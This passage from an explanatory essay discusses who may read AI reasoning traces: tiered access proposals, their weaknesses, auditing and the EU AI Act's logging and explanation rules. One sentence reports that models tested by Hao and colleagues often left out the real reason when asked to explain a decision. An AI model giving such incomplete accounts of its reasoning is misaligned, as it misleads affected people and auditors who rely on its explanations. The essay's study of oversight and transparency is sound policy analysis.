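The traces must also still exist when the auditor arrives. When customers choose not to have their responses stored on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI sends them the reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back when they want the model to continue from it. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the same purpose. A clinic couldn't read these copies, but it could save them, and an auditor could in principle ask the company to decrypt them. The clinic would have to start saving them before anything went wrong.

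### Access by type of reader

Chen and colleagues propose separate tiers of access for academics, businesses and the general public. Academics would get the raw traces, along with the model's confidence scores and uncertainty intervals. In return, they would accept ethics reviews for sensitive subjects and agree not to pass the traces on or use them commercially.

Businesses would pay licence fees based on their size, the number of requests and the risk of the application. Outside auditors would check whether they complied, and digital watermarks would help trace leaked text. A business that broke the rules could be fined up to 200% of its licence fee and permanently lose access. Members of the public would see the simplified steps with a warning about mistakes, and could switch to a more detailed version.

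The proposal gives researchers much more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer API customers, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Distillation:** One purpose of academic access is to help researchers build small models, which is exactly what the companies want to prevent. If 1,000 well-chosen traces are enough, a single leak could do lasting damage. A ban on sharing traces also wouldn't stop a university from publishing a model trained on them.
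- **Content:** Because access depends on the reader's category, a researcher might receive dangerous instructions, while a member of the public couldn't read the unedited trace of a harmless sum.
- **Presentation:** The public version would leave out "speculative detours", which may include the doubts a reader most needs to see. The exam study by Palod and colleagues is a reason for caution, because an argument written to support the answer was the only format that raised acceptance of wrong answers.
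- **Warnings:** The same disclaimer would appear on every trace, so it couldn't help users tell doubtful answers from reliable ones.
- **Auditing:** Auditors would mainly check whether businesses and developers followed the rules. The proposal doesn't give them a right to see the traces and scores behind decisions to withhold.

The Social Science Research Council instead suggests giving full traces to businesses that use AI in critical applications, giving safety researchers enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and making sure that regulators can audit the decisions of high-risk systems. A hospital would have a stronger claim to the reasoning than under the plan by Chen and colleagues, where its access would depend partly on what it could pay. But giving many businesses full traces would make distillation harder to prevent.

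A combined rule could set limits based on the reader's category, then use the content of each trace to decide what to show within those limits. Lena would get a trace only if it passed the checks for errors and private data. A clinic employee would see private data needed for the job, and an auditor could read everything, including the scores. Each kind of reader would need a separate calibration, because a diagnosis that counts as a leak to Lena may be routine information for the employee.

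### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't give users a general right to read a model's reasoning. Once Article 86 applies, a person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation could probably do this without showing the trace. It shouldn't simply ask the model for an explanation, because the models tested by Hao and colleagues often left out the real reason.

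Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users of these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify whether the logs have to include reasoning traces, so a company could log each answer without the text an auditor would need to explain it.

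Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to request access to them through an API or other technical means, including source code. This could help regulators examine hidden traces, but the article gives no such access to customers or independent researchers. A billing assistant like the one at Lena's clinic probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so neither the right to an explanation nor the logging duty would help her find out why the model added her credit.
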